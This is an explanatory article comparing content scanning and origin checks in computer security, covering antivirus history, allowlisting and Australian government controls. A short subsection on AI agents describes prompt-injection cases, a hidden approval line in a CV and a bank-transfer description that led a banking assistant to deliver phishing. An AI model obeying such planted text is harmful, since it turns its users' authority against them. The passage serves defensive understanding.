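# Content scanning and origin checks in computer security: antivirus, spam and AI agents

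## Two ways to decide what to trust: inspect the content or check its origin

Much of computer security comes down to deciding whether a computer should run a program, deliver a message or carry out a request that arrives from outside. Defenders have two basic ways to decide. Content scanning means examining what the item contains for signs of harm. An origin check means establishing who made or sent the item and deciding on that basis, whatever it contains. A mailroom clerk could similarly X-ray every parcel or accept parcels only from couriers the firm already knows.

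Both clerks make mistakes. The clerk with the X-ray can miss the dangerous part of a parcel if it is disguised well enough. Disguise doesn't affect the clerk who checks couriers, but that clerk will let in a parcel that someone tampered with at a trusted courier's depot. Security engineers call both mistakes false negatives, meaning that a harmful item got through. The clerk who checks couriers will also turn away a harmless parcel from a stranger, which is a false positive.

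A defender also needs a rule for items that nobody has judged yet. Default permit accepts anything not on a list of bad items, while default deny refuses anything not on a list of good ones. Schneier (2011), in *Schneier-Ranum Face-Off on Whitelisting and Blacklisting*, gives examples from outside computing. A casino admits everyone except the few people in its black book, while an office door opens only for people with a key. Passport control keeps both lists, and officers spend most of their effort on travellers on neither. Older writing calls the two lists a blacklist and a whitelist, but the second is now usually called an allowlist.

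The choice between scanning content and checking origin is separate from the choice between default permit and default deny. Content scanning tends to go with default permit and origin checks with default deny, but all four combinations are in use.

| | Default permit | Default deny |
|---|---|---|
| Content scanning | Baggage X-ray; antivirus software | Coin slot that tests size and weight; web server that answers only correctly formed requests |
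| Origin check | Casino with a list of banned players; mail server that refuses known spammers | Office door lock; phone that runs only programs from its maker's store |

Knowing where a request came from is not enough to decide whether to grant it. Authentication establishes who a party is, and authorization establishes what that party may do. At a bank, an identity card authenticates the customer, but the bank's records determine whether that customer may draw on a particular account. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, distinguish the terms because each corresponds to a different failure. A program can present a valid credential and still lack the authority for the action it requests.

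An old incident shows how that can happen without a forged identity. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates source code, at the computer time-sharing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write to its own directory, where it recorded usage statistics and where the company also kept its billing file. A user ran the compiler and named the billing file as the destination for some optional output. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, found it valid, and let the compiler overwrite the billing records. Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and had no way to specify which one it was using. He called a program that an outsider tricks into using its own authority on the outsider's behalf a confused deputy.

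### Ranum's case against "enumerating badness"

Marcus Ranum's much-discussed essay *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005) argues for default deny. Ranum, who had written firewall software to control traffic between networks, ranked default permit as the most common bad idea in the field, followed by "enumerating badness", the habit of listing every known threat to detect or block it.

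Ranum's core argument is that keeping a list of the good programs on a computer is far less work than keeping a list of all the bad ones. A typical antivirus package of the time tracked more than 75,000 viruses. Ranum regularly ran about 15 programs on his own computer and kept another 20 or 30 for occasional use, a total he rounded to "30 or so". The list of bad programs also keeps growing. Ranum cited industry analysts' estimates of 200 to 700 new threats a month, which is low by today's standards.

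How a policy treats an item on neither list matters more than the counts. Under default permit, a new virus can run until somebody finds it, works out how to recognise it and sends the update to every customer. Under default deny, it does not run, even if the defender never learns that it exists. Ranum therefore saw a product's need for regular updates as a sign of a flawed approach, along with its failure to stop a new worm because it cannot yet recognise it.

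Ranum gave two examples from practice. A client with a banking website wanted to use its load balancer, a device that distributes incoming web traffic, to divert known attacks. Ranum persuaded the client to list every correctly formed address on the site and divert everything else, and reported that the site had "withstood the test of time quite well". Ranum also wrote a tool for reading system logs in 1994. The first version searched for known signs of trouble. The second discarded entries Ranum knew were uninteresting and reported the rest. It found faults that Ranum would never have thought to look for.

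These are an engineer's recollections, with no comparison site or failure counts. The examples also favor the argument because the person drawing up each list controlled what it described. The bank had built its own website and could list every valid address on it, and Ranum had picked all 30 programs on the computer.

### What the argument assumes

The comparison of 30 with 75,000 is decisive only if the set of good items is small, known, slow to change, and harmless. Critics have challenged most of these conditions.

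Carey Nachenberg of the antivirus company Symantec, which sold the product that Ranum was attacking, disputed the size of the list. In Silicon UK's *Whitelisting is good for ATMs, not so good for humans*, Nachenberg argued that people install millions of legitimate applications every day from hundreds of thousands of software makers, so hardly any company could keep a complete and current list. Ranum was counting the programs on one machine, while Nachenberg was counting the programs on everyone's, so the size of the list depends on who has to keep it. A list for a single computer can be short even if a vendor's list for all its customers would be enormous. Nachenberg proposed a hybrid that relied on reputation, a record of past behaviour attached to a program or a web address.

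Ranum anticipated the objection that nobody knows what belongs on the list. In the essay, an executive protests that a large company's network is too complicated for anyone to know every program on it, and Ranum asks how a chief technology officer can hold that title without knowing what the technology is doing. The reply has some force, since a company that doesn't know roughly what it runs will struggle to plan, but it doesn't make the list easier to write. Daniel Miessler, in a response to the essay, agreed with the principle but pointed out that most administrators look after systems that other people wrote and chose, and "barely have the power to ask for patches to be installed". Miessler thought default deny belonged in the design of future products, which concedes a good deal to Ranum but offers little to someone defending an existing network.

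How stable a list of allowed programs is depends on what the computer is for. Schneier observed that a fixed list suits a machine in a hotel lobby, which needs only a browser and a few business programs. A general-purpose computer is meant to run things its owner has not thought of yet. Even a fixed set of programs requires changes to the list, because each update replaces a listed file with a new one. Recognising programs by their publisher avoids some of that upkeep, but default deny then relies on an origin check, and somebody must still choose the publishers. On the iPhone, Apple chooses them. Schneier noted that owners give up some liberty for the added security, a trade many buyers seemed content to make.

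The assumption that good items do no harm gets the least attention in the debate and may be the weakest of the four. A list of approved programs controls which programs may start, but not what they do afterwards with the input they receive. Hardy's compiler would have been on any sensible list at Tymshare. Ranum knew that reputable software has security flaws, and argued in the same essay that developers should design programs to be secure instead of patching them one flaw at a time. That is a separate remedy, which whoever maintains the list usually cannot apply.

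Given these objections, few practitioners have chosen only one method. In *Is Antivirus Dead?*, another of his exchanges with Ranum, Schneier replied that when someone asks whether to do A or B for best security, the answer is almost always both, unless time or money forces a choice.

### Errors at scale

How much a defender can rely on content scanning depends on its error rates, and even low rates can produce many errors when there are many items to scan. Suppose that 1,000 of 1,000,000 incoming items are attacks, and a scanner catches 99% of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of the 999,000 harmless items. It stops 990 attacks, misses 10, and raises 999 false alarms. Slightly under half of its 1,989 alarms are real.

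That last proportion depends heavily on how rare attacks are. If *p* is the share of items that are attacks, *d* the share of attacks that the scanner catches and *f* the share of harmless items that it flags, then the chance that an alarm is real is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

With *p* at one in a thousand, this comes to about 50%. With the same scanner and only 10 attacks in the million, it falls to about 1%. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) applied the same reasoning to software that watches computer logs for break-ins, using the example of a small office that generates 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two break-ins, each leaving traces in 10 records. Even a detector that never missed a break-in would need a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real.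 Axelsson had no experiments on security staff, but studies of control rooms in power stations and factories suggested that most operators stop believing an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. Too many false positives can therefore lead to false negatives too, because staff stop checking the scanner's alarms.

Whether 10 misses in 1,000 are acceptable depends on how much harm a miss does. If the items are emails and the attacks are advertisements for pills, ten people each spend a second deleting one. The 999 false alarms are probably the worse error, since one of them could be a job offer in a spam folder. If the items are payment orders, ten misses are ten thefts, and the money may be gone for good. A false alarm there means a delay and a phone call to the customer, so a bank can flag far more orders, although scanning will still miss some attacks.

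Attackers can try again, so even a small chance of getting past a scanner adds up. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of passing, an attacker who made 100 attempts would get at least one through about 63% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, which often favours the attacker, who can vary the disguise until a version works and then send that version to everyone. The programmer Simon Willison writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that catching 95% of attacks is "very much a failing grade" in web application security. The strength of an origin check depends instead on how hard it is to forge or borrow an approved identity.

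### The same choice for AI agents

The same choice arises with AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools, for example to send mail or move money. An agent has to read emails, web pages and documents written by strangers, and an attacker can plant text in them that makes the agent act on the attacker's behalf. This is called prompt injection. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it for interview. The model receives the recruiter's instructions and the CV as one run of text, with no enforced boundary between them. An agent that obeys the hidden line is a confused deputy, because it uses the recruiter's authority to serve the applicant. Everything an agent reads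 can be scanned for hidden instructions, but David C is wary of blocking known bad phrases, since an attacker can reword an attack without limit. Ranum made the same complaint about virus lists, and David C likewise advises putting firm limits on what the system can do. Checking where the text came from can also miss an attack. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a test in which their security company sent a customer of the online bank Bunq a transfer of €0.02 with instructions in the description field. When the customer asked the bank's assistant about recent transactions, the assistant could deliver a phishing message, a fraudulent request that appeared to come from the bank. The transfer was genuine, so confirming its origin would not have exposed the attack.

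## Antivirus signature scanning

Antivirus software has traditionally worked by default permit, allowing any program it does not recognise as malicious. Virus writers could study the scanners, and they responded by making their programs harder to recognise. *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* (Nachenberg, 1997) traces this contest up to late 1996, when virus writers had produced more than 10,000 viruses for DOS, then a common operating system on personal computers.

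### Searching for known bytes

A computer virus spreads by inserting a copy of itself into other programs. When someone runs an infected program, the virus runs first, infects more files, and then starts the original program so that nothing seems wrong.

The earliest viruses made exact copies of themselves, so they were easy to find. An analyst at an antivirus company examined a sample and picked out a sequence of bytes, called a signature, that occurred in every copy of the virus but in no other program. The scanner read every program file on the disk from beginning to end and reported any file that contained a signature on its list.

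Reading whole files was slow on the processors of the time, and the list kept growing. Antivirus companies noticed that most viruses were under 4 kilobytes long and attached themselves to the beginning or end of a program, so a scanner could find most of them by reading less than 8 kilobytes of each file. They then narrowed the search further with entry-point scanning. The entry point is the place in a program where the computer starts executing instructions, and almost all viruses put themselves there, or put a jump there that led to them, to be sure of running. The scanner worked as follows:

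1. Find the program's entry point.
2. Read the instruction at that location.
3. If the instruction jumps to another location, go there and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise, search the bytes at that location for virus signatures.

### Encrypted and polymorphic viruses

Virus writers then stopped making identical copies. An encrypted virus has a scrambled body and a short decryption routine that unscrambles it when the infected program runs. Most such viruses used a new key for each infection, so the body looked different every time. Nachenberg illustrated this by shifting letters along the alphabet. "VIRUS" becomes "WJSVT" with a key of 1 and "XKTWU" with a key of 2, so no virus signature taken from the scrambled body would match both.

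The decryption routine in an encrypted virus had to stay unencrypted so that the processor could run it. It was also the same in every copy, so scanners searched for it. But these routines were short, many with only 10 to 15 distinctive bytes, and a short signature is more likely to turn up in a harmless program. To reduce false positives, antivirus companies added a second check called x-raying. When the scanner found a suspicious routine, it tried to decrypt the suspected virus using a few simple schemes. This often worked, because many virus writers used weak encryption.

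A polymorphic virus changes the decryption routine as well. It carries a mutation engine, which writes a new routine for each infection, using different instructions to do the same job. Some engines could generate billions of billions of billions of routines, so scanners had no fixed bytes to search for. At first, antivirus companies wrote a separate detection program for each of the harder polymorphic viruses. These programs took trained analysts a lot of work to write, slowed the scanner down and produced more false positives, because some of the generated routines looked much like legitimate code.

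### Generic decryption

In the mid-1990s several companies adopted generic decryption, a method that works because a polymorphic virus must decrypt its body before it can spread. The scanner runs a suspect program in an emulator, a simulated computer where the program can do no damage. At intervals, the scanner searches the parts of the simulated memory that the program has changed. If the program is infected, the virus's own decryption routine eventually exposes its unchanging body, and an ordinary signature matches it. With this method, analysts could add detection for a new polymorphic virus in minutes or hours instead of days or months.

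It was hard to decide when an emulator should stop running a program. Most programs are clean, and the emulator will find no virus in a clean program however long it runs. Nachenberg estimated that running each program for five minutes would catch almost all polymorphic viruses, but no user would wait that long. An emulator that stopped after 15 instructions could miss a virus whose routine began with instructions that did nothing.

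Attackers could also exploit differences between the emulator and a real processor. A virus written for Intel's 80286 chip might not decrypt itself in an emulator of the newer 80486, so the scanner would miss it, but it could still infect older machines. Emulating each program on all roughly 20 processor types in use would have made the scanner too slow.

Nachenberg compared the stopping problem to Alan Turing's proof that no program can always determine whether another program will ever finish running.

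### Cohen's proof that no scanner can be perfect

Fred Cohen, an early researcher of computer viruses, had already proved a similar limit on virus detection. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) defines a virus as a program that can infect other programs by modifying them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. The proof, in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984), concerns a detector that always answers correctly.

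Suppose that someone has written such a detector, *D*. Given any program, *D* answers "yes" if the program is a virus and "no" if it is not. An attacker can then write a program that Cohen called the contradictory virus. It runs *D* on itself and acts on the answer:

- If *D* answers "yes", the program infects nothing.
- If *D* answers "no", the program infects another program.

If *D* answers "yes", the program never infects anything, so it is not a virus and *D* is wrong. If *D* answers "no", the program infects other programs, so it is a virus and *D* is wrong. A perfect detector therefore cannot exist. Cohen used a similar construction to show that no program can always tell whether two altered versions of a virus are equivalent.

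The result rules out a detector that is right about every possible program, but not one that is right about nearly all the programs people encounter. Cohen pointed out that a suitable detector can catch any particular virus. The example virus in the paper put the number 1234567 in the first line of each file it infected, so that it would not infect the same file twice. A defender could replace the command that runs programs with one that refuses to run any file containing that number. The attacker could then change the number to 123456, and the defender would have to start again.

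The proof also does not rule out detectors that make mistakes. A scanner that flagged every program would never miss a virus, but it would make the computer unusable. Cohen suggested accepting some false positives and some missed viruses in order to catch a large number, and this is roughly what antivirus companies went on to sell. *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) likewise argues that the theory should lead defenders to look for methods that work well in practice.

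Cohen's point about behaviour has mattered more to working defenders. When a program's appearance cannot settle whether it is a virus, watching its behaviour may not settle it either, because a virus uses the same operating system services as other programs. Cohen called these services "legitimate in legitimate uses". For example, programmers routinely use a compiler to compile a new version of itself. Such a compiler meets the definition of a virus, because it modifies a program to include an altered copy of itself. Cohen also described a virus that would request the user's permission and then compress programs to save disk space. Whether such an action is harmful depends on who wanted it done, and a scanner often cannot determine this from the program's code.

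### The growth in malware

Even if analysts can write a signature for any particular virus, they have to keep up with the number of new ones. Symantec's *Internet Security Threat Report* (2008) gives 6,260 new threats for the second half of 2002 and 499,811 for the second half of 2007, about 80 times as many. Most of the growth came in the last year, up from 74,482 in the second half of 2006. Symantec attributed the jump to organised groups that paid programmers to produce new malware (viruses and other harmful software).

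Symantec's *Internet Security Threat Report* (2009) gives 1,656,227 new threats for 2008, up from 624,267 in 2007. That is about 4,500 a day, and over 60% of the roughly 2.6 million threats the company had ever detected. Symantec also described the 2008 figure as a count of new signatures, so it indicates how much work signature scanning had come to require. The company had earlier put the 2007 total at 711,912, so the two reports' figures do not form a single series.

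More recent counts are far higher. Kaspersky, another antivirus company, detected an average of 500,000 malicious files a day in 2025, according to its press release in The Daily Star, *Half a million malicious files detected per day in 2025*. Symantec had counted about that many in the entire second half of 2007. *Malware*, a statistics page from the German testing institute AV-TEST, gives more than 450,000 a day, including programs that are merely unwanted. Both counts include variants of the same program, which attackers can generate automatically in large numbers.

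One signature can sometimes match a huge number of variants. Bellovin (2012), in *Restricting Anti-Virus Won't Work*, imagines a malicious program that displays a 30-letter message and tries to evade detection by switching letters between upper and lower case. This gives 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) versions, but a pattern that ignores case matches all of them. To write such a pattern, an analyst has to understand how the malware varies, which may require several samples.

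### The debate over whether antivirus is dead

By the late 2000s, security specialists were openly debating whether signature scanning was still worthwhile. Critics such as Ranum objected to the delay before each new signature arrives. Attackers can also test their malware in advance by buying the same antivirus products as everyone else or using free websites that run many scanners on a file at once. Bellovin quotes Kaspersky's conclusion that attackers had tested their malware against all the relevant products before releasing it.

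Signature scanning is especially likely to miss malware aimed at only a few victims. Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment equipment, and Flame, which spied on computers in the Middle East, both escaped detection at first. According to Bellovin, they were so rare that antivirus companies had no samples or had not analysed the ones they had well enough to write a signature. One company later searched its archive and found samples of Flame from 2010 and 2011 that its automated systems had collected but never marked for closer examination.

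In 2014 Brian Dye, an executive at Symantec, a leading antivirus company, told the *Wall Street Journal* that antivirus "is dead" and estimated that it caught about 45% of attacks.

In the 2009 exchange with Ranum, Schneier conceded many of the critics' points but argued that antivirus, though "neither necessary nor sufficient for security", was "still a good idea". An up-to-date scanner stops a great many common threats, works in the background and can be free. He thought this an easy choice for average users, who open attachments and download programs without much care. If given a list of permitted programs instead, they would probably dismiss the warnings or think the computer was broken. He also expected employees to connect to company networks from phones and home computers that the company didn't control, and thought a simple scanner at the edge of the network would still be useful.

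Several readers disputed the claim that nobody would notice the software running, saying it slowed their computers considerably. One raised the more serious objection that antivirus software gives attackers another target, because it has bugs like any other program, runs with administrator privileges and opens files from every source.

Much of the disagreement comes from imagining different attackers. A spy agency that prepares malware for one target can test it against scanners beforehand, so signatures offer little protection. The average user mostly faces malware that is already circulating, which a scanner can recognise once the scanner's maker has a signature for it. The cost of that protection has also fallen since Schneier wrote. Microsoft introduced a separate antivirus product in 2009 and built its successor into Windows 8 and later versions, according to *Microsoft*, a page from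 the independent testing organisation AV-Comparatives.

### Reputation, behaviour monitoring and machine learning

Antivirus companies kept their signatures but added methods that do not need a signature for every file. Symantec predicted in 2009 that reputation would become increasingly important. In a typical reputation system, the scanner computes a short fingerprint of a file and sends it to the antivirus company's servers, which look up what the company knows about the file, such as how many customers have it, when it first appeared and who published it. Polymorphic malware does badly in this check because each copy has a fingerprint that the servers have no record of, but new programs from small software companies do badly for the same reason.

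Reputation checks add something like an origin check to antivirus software, because the software assesses a file by its history and publisher instead of its instructions. They also avoid some problems with central scanning. Bellovin had objected that uploading every suspect file would overload networks and expose confidential documents. A reputation check sends a fingerprint instead of the file. The fingerprint is tiny and does not disclose the document, although the scanner still needs an internet connection to look it up.

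Behaviour monitoring watches a program while it runs on the real computer and blocks or reverses changes typical of malware. It can catch a program that looked harmless in a scan, but it faces the difficulty Cohen described. Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, reads and rewrites thousands of documents, but so does legitimate disk-encryption software.

Antivirus companies also train machine learning models on large collections of harmful and harmless files. The model scores each new file by how closely it resembles known malware, so it can catch a malicious file that no analyst has seen. The company chooses the score at which its product blocks a file. A lower threshold catches more malware but also blocks more legitimate programs.

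### Test results from 2026

AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) gives some idea of how much the newer methods add. In March 2026 the organisation tested 20 consumer products on Windows 11 against 10,000 malware samples. It scanned the samples with each product, offline and online, and then ran any the product had missed. A product failed on a sample if it did not prevent or undo all of the malware's changes within a set time.

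| Stage of the test | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected by a scan without internet | 56.1% | 91.2% | 98.6% |
| Detected by a scan with internet | 88.2% | 96.8% | 99.1% |
| Stopped before, during or after running | 99.09% | 99.79% | 99.98% |

On average, scanning with an internet connection missed about 320 of the 10,000 samples, and the protections that operate once a program runs cut this to 21. Individual products let through between 2 and 91 samples. AV-Comparatives says that keeping some detection methods in the cloud makes it harder for malware authors to adapt to them quickly.

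These results are compatible with Dye's much lower estimate because the test measured something different. AV-Comparatives chose recent malware that was common among ordinary users and stopped collecting it about a month before the test, so antivirus companies had time to encounter most of it. A product could score 99.9% on this test and still miss new or rare malware like Flame.

AV-TEST reported similar success in March and April 2026. *The best security solutions for Windows 11* (Selinger, 2026) reports that 8 of 14 products detected every sample in a test of more than 12,000, some of them brand new. The weakest products scored 91.7% and 96.2% in parts of the test.

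The institute also copied more than 1.5 million harmless programs onto each computer, and 13 of the 14 products wrongly flagged at most two. At two false alarms in 1.5 million, nearly 90% of a scanner's alarms would be real even if only one file in 100,000 were malicious. The imaginary scanner in the earlier calculation did far worse, wrongly flagging one harmless item in a thousand.

The false positives that remain tend to fall on less familiar software. AV-Comparatives recorded between 2 and 54 false alarms per product, but did not publish the number of clean files, so false alarm rates cannot be calculated. *Details of False Alarms* (2026) lists the excuses that some antivirus companies offer for flagging harmless programs. One is that the program was too new to have reached the company's list of known good files. Another is that other companies' products had flagged it too. Some of the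 errors came from machine learning, including six of Sophos's 19 false alarms, which were labelled "Generic ML".

AV-Comparatives warns that a product can easily score well on malware if its maker tolerates more false positives. But more false alarms do not guarantee a good score. Panda had the most, 54, and also the lowest detection rates both online and offline, while Microsoft's product had 3 and stopped 99.93% of the malware. False alarms can also increase when a computer is offline, because the scanner can no longer check the cloud's list of known good files. The low error rates of modern antivirus software therefore depend partly on such allowlists.

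### Faulty updates

A single false positive can do great damage even when the false positive rate is low, because an antivirus company sends the same update to all its customers. On 21 April 2010, McAfee released an update that misidentified svchost.exe, an essential part of Windows, as a virus. Affected computers running Windows XP lost their network connections or restarted repeatedly. In a test on a large set of clean files, such a mistake may count as one false positive, the same as an error about a program with fifty users.

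An update can also cause harm without misidentifying any files. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed new detection data that its software could not read correctly. The software ran in the core of Windows, so when it failed, the whole computer crashed. Microsoft estimated that the failure affected 8.5 million computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 90 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not start up to receive the fix, and technicians had to repair them one at a time.

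## Application allowlisting

Antivirus companies use lists of known good files to keep their scanners from flagging harmless programs. With application allowlisting, the computer runs only the programs on such a list and blocks everything else, including malware that no analyst has seen. Ranum recommended this default-deny policy, which government guidance now often calls application control.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's agency for electronic intelligence and computer security, defines application allowlisting to cover scripts, installers, drivers and the software libraries that programs load, as well as ordinary programs. An attacker can use any kind of file that the list does not cover, so if it covers only ordinary programs, the same malware can be written as a script. Scripts are awkward to control because another program, such as Windows PowerShell, reads them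 and carries out their instructions. That program is usually on the list already, so it has to check each script it opens against the list.

### Recognising an approved program

When someone opens a program, the operating system compares the file with the administrator's rules before running it. A rule can identify the file by its exact contents, its location or its publisher. Suppose a company wants its staff to use version 5.1 of a PDF reader from a firm called Example Software, and a month later the firm releases version 5.2 to fix a security flaw.

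A hash rule identifies a file by its contents. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from every byte of a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a hash 64 characters long. Changing a single byte gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same one. If the administrator has listed only the hash of version 5.1, Windows blocks version 5.2 until the administrator adds the new hash. The administrator should also delete the old hash, or an attacker could bring back version 5.1 and exploit the flaw that the update fixed. A hash rule establishes only that somebody approved the file, and does not check its contents for signs of harm.

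A path rule allows everything in a particular folder, such as C:\Program Files\Reader, to run. When version 5.2 replaces version 5.1 in that folder, it runs without any work by the administrator. But any other file in the folder will run too, so the protection depends on who can put files there. Ordinary users normally can't write to Program Files, but they can write to their own downloads folder, and a path rule for that folder would allow whatever they downloaded. Ordinary users can also write to some subfolders of the main Windows folder, and a rule for the whole folder would cover those too.

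A publisher rule relies on a digital signature. Example Software signs each release with a private key that only the firm should hold. A certificate authority, a company that checks the identity of software makers, issues a certificate linking that key to the firm's name. Windows can then confirm that Example Software signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. If the administrator approves Example Software's reader from version 5.1 onward, version 5.2 runs without any change to the rule. Once everyone has the update, the administrator can raise the minimum to 5.2 to block the flawed version.

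With a publisher rule, the administrator approves version 5.2 before it exists, and so relies on Example Software not to sign anything harmful. Publisher rules also do not work for unsigned programs, which include many tools that companies write for themselves. A rule may stop working if another company buys Example Software and signs the next release under its own name.

| Rule | When version 5.2 arrives | What else the rule lets in |
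|---|---|---|
| Hash | Blocked until the administrator lists it | Nothing, but the old version stays approved until someone removes it |
| Path | Runs at once | Any file that someone manages to put in the folder |
| Publisher | Runs at once | Anything the firm signs that fits the rule |

Organisations usually mix publisher, hash and path rules. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Application control*, a configuration template for Windows computers, combines all three. An administrator might use publisher rules for commercial software, hash rules for unsigned tools, and path rules for folders that only administrators can change.

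### Allowlisting in Windows

Microsoft has included allowlisting in Windows since Windows XP in 2001. The first version, Software Restriction Policies, supported hash, path and certificate rules, but permitted every program unless an administrator changed the default. A certificate rule also accepted everything signed with that certificate, so an administrator could not limit the rule to one product or version.

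AppLocker, introduced with Windows 7 in 2009, made publisher rules more precise. Administrators could specify a product, a file name and a minimum version, and could set different rules for different groups of employees. AppLocker could also draft rules by examining a computer that already had the right software. In audit mode, it blocked nothing but recorded what it would have blocked.

Microsoft introduced a stricter system with Windows 10 in 2015. It is now called App Control for Business, but older documents call it Device Guard or Windows Defender Application Control. Its rules apply to the whole computer, including drivers, which run in the core of Windows. An organisation can digitally sign its policy so that an intruder with administrator rights cannot simply replace it with a more lenient one. Microsoft recommends App Control over AppLocker for resisting attackers.

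App Control can also approve software automatically if the company's own distribution tool installed it, which saves the administrator from writing a rule for each program. Independent products had offered similar shortcuts years earlier. eWeek's *Bit9 Stops Malware with Whitelist* describes one that could trust particular folders, users, publishers and self-updating programs so that it blocked fewer legitimate programs. Each shortcut reduces upkeep by letting someone or something other than the administrator add to the list, so an attacker who takes over a trusted updater can add to it too.

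These tools all need an administrator to write the rules, and most home computers don't have one. Microsoft added Smart App Control to Windows 11 in 2022 for people without an administrator, and maintains the list itself. When a program starts, Windows uses a Microsoft cloud service to predict whether it is likely to be safe. Windows runs programs that the service rates as safe with high confidence and blocks those it rates as harmful. If the service can't make a confident prediction, Windows runs the program only if it has a valid digital signature.

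The owner cannot make an exception for one program without turning off the whole feature. Windows also starts the feature in a trial period, and turns it off if it would interfere too often with what the owner does. Software developers are especially likely to have trouble with it because they constantly run programs they have just built.

### Australia's "Top 4"

Allowlisting received its most prominent official endorsement in Australia. *Top four mitigation strategies to protect your ICT system* (2012), from the Defence Signals Directorate (renamed the Australian Signals Directorate in 2013), listed it first among four measures for government computers. The other three were installing security updates for applications, installing them for operating systems, and limiting the number of people with administrator rights. According to the agency, at least 85% of the intrusions it responded to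 in 2011 used unsophisticated techniques that the four measures "as a package" would have mitigated.

That figure does not show how much allowlisting would have achieved alone. An intrusion might start with an email attachment that exploits a flaw in an out-of-date PDF reader. The reader then downloads and starts a malicious program, and the intruder uses the victim's administrator rights to spread to other computers. Updating the reader would stop the first step, allowlisting would probably stop the second, and tighter control of administrator rights would hinder the third. The intrusion counts toward the 85% regardless of which measure would have stopped it, so the figure would be the same whether allowlisting alone could have stopped nearly all of these intrusions or security updates could have done so without it.

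The 85% figure is also the agency's judgement of what would have happened, and no experiment compared protected computers with unprotected ones. It covers only intrusions the agency knew about, which probably leaves out some of the stealthiest. The agency expected the package to protect against intrusion attempts of low to moderate sophistication.

The four measures came from a list of 35. The February 2014 edition, the Cyber Security Operations Centre's *Strategies to Mitigate Targeted Cyber Intrusions* (2014), again ranked allowlisting first and ranked signature-based antivirus software 30th. The centre, part of the directorate, explained that signatures are reactive and have difficulty with targeted malware that antivirus companies have not yet seen. It ranked 22nd the antivirus software that used reputation and heuristics (general rules for spotting suspicious files). The 2012 edition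 had ranked all antivirus software together, in 25th place.

The low rank for signatures makes sense for a list about targeted intrusions, but it is much weaker evidence of how well they work against the common malware that home users mostly face. The centre still advised departments to use antivirus products from different companies on their desktop computers and at the edge of the network.

Some readers were misinterpreting the numbered ranks, so the Australian Signals Directorate later replaced them with a suggested order of implementation for each type of threat. The newer list rates each measure's effectiveness and estimates its cost.

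| Measure | Effectiveness | User resistance | Upfront cost | Upkeep cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application control | Essential | Medium | High | Medium |
| Antivirus with heuristics and reputation | Very good | Low | Low | Low |
| Antivirus with signatures | Limited | Low | Low | Low |

An organisation may install antivirus software first even if it agrees that allowlisting protects better, because antivirus is cheap and few employees object to it.

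### Adoption in the Australian government

The Australian government made the four measures compulsory for its departments in 2013. Numerous audits exposed years of poor compliance, according to iTnews' *ACSC reinstates level zero maturity rating in Essential Eight*. The agency later expanded the four measures into the Essential Eight, with maturity levels from 0 to 3 for each. Since July 2022, departments and other bodies that are legally part of the central government have had to reach Level 2 on all eight.

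The Australian Signals Directorate's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025) gives the most recent survey results. In the 2024–25 financial year, 48% of the government bodies surveyed had reached Level 2 or higher for application control, up from 36% a year earlier but down from 57% the year before that. Application control ranked sixth among the eight measures. Restricting macros, which are small programs embedded in Microsoft Office documents, ranked first at 81%.

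In November 2023 the directorate made Level 2 harder to reach, so the drop from 57% to 36% does not mean that agencies abandoned their allowlists. Agencies now had to review their rules every year and adopt a blocklist that Microsoft recommends, which had previously been a requirement only for Level 3. The blocklist contains legitimate programs that attackers can use to get around an allowlist. The directorate moved it to Level 2 because attackers were increasingly using software already present on their victims' computers. Level 2 therefore combines a default-deny policy with a blocklist that somebody has to keep up to date.

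The 48% also understates how many bodies use some form of allowlisting, because a body that has a list but skips the annual review falls short of Level 2. And 79 of the 180 bodies that answered were government companies and corporations, which the rule does not bind. But the bodies assessed themselves, so the figure could also be too high. Even so, adoption is low for a measure that the government's own security agency had ranked first more than a decade earlier. Old technology is part of the reason, as 59% of the bodies said it had affected their ability to implement the Essential Eight.

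In October 2026 the agency launched a successor to the framework. Information Age's *ASD overhauls Essential Eight with new cyber framework* (2026) describes the new version as more flexible about how organisations achieve their security goals. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *ASD Essentials*, both frameworks will remain available during the transition, and organisations should keep meeting their existing obligations until regulators announce changes.

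### Who has to keep the list

Nachenberg objected that no company could keep a complete list of the world's legitimate software. Supporters of allowlisting reply that a company needs only a list of the software on its own computers. It can start with a freshly installed computer that it knows to be clean, which a columnist for the trade magazine eWeek considered the natural first step. The columnist had seen many obstacles to adoption, but after talking to readers and vendors became a little more hopeful about allowlisting in businesses.

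The Cyber Security Operations Centre advised organisations to run an allowlist in audit mode first, so that it records which programs people use without blocking any. Administrators can turn that record into a software inventory, write rules from it, and then begin blocking. The centre suggested starting with senior executives and their assistants, who are likely targets and usually need little more than an email program, a web browser and Microsoft Office. It added that an executive who opened a malicious attachment and learned that the allowlist had stopped it might support extending the system to everyone else.

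The centre also warned that if administrators list the hash of every new file, including files that cannot run, the list can grow so large that employees have to wait to log in. Deployment is easier where the organisation already has a good process for approving changes to its computers. The reply to Nachenberg is probably weakest here, because a company must know what software it runs and keep that knowledge current as the software changes. Part of the high upfront cost in the Australian ratings comes from finding out what the company runs.

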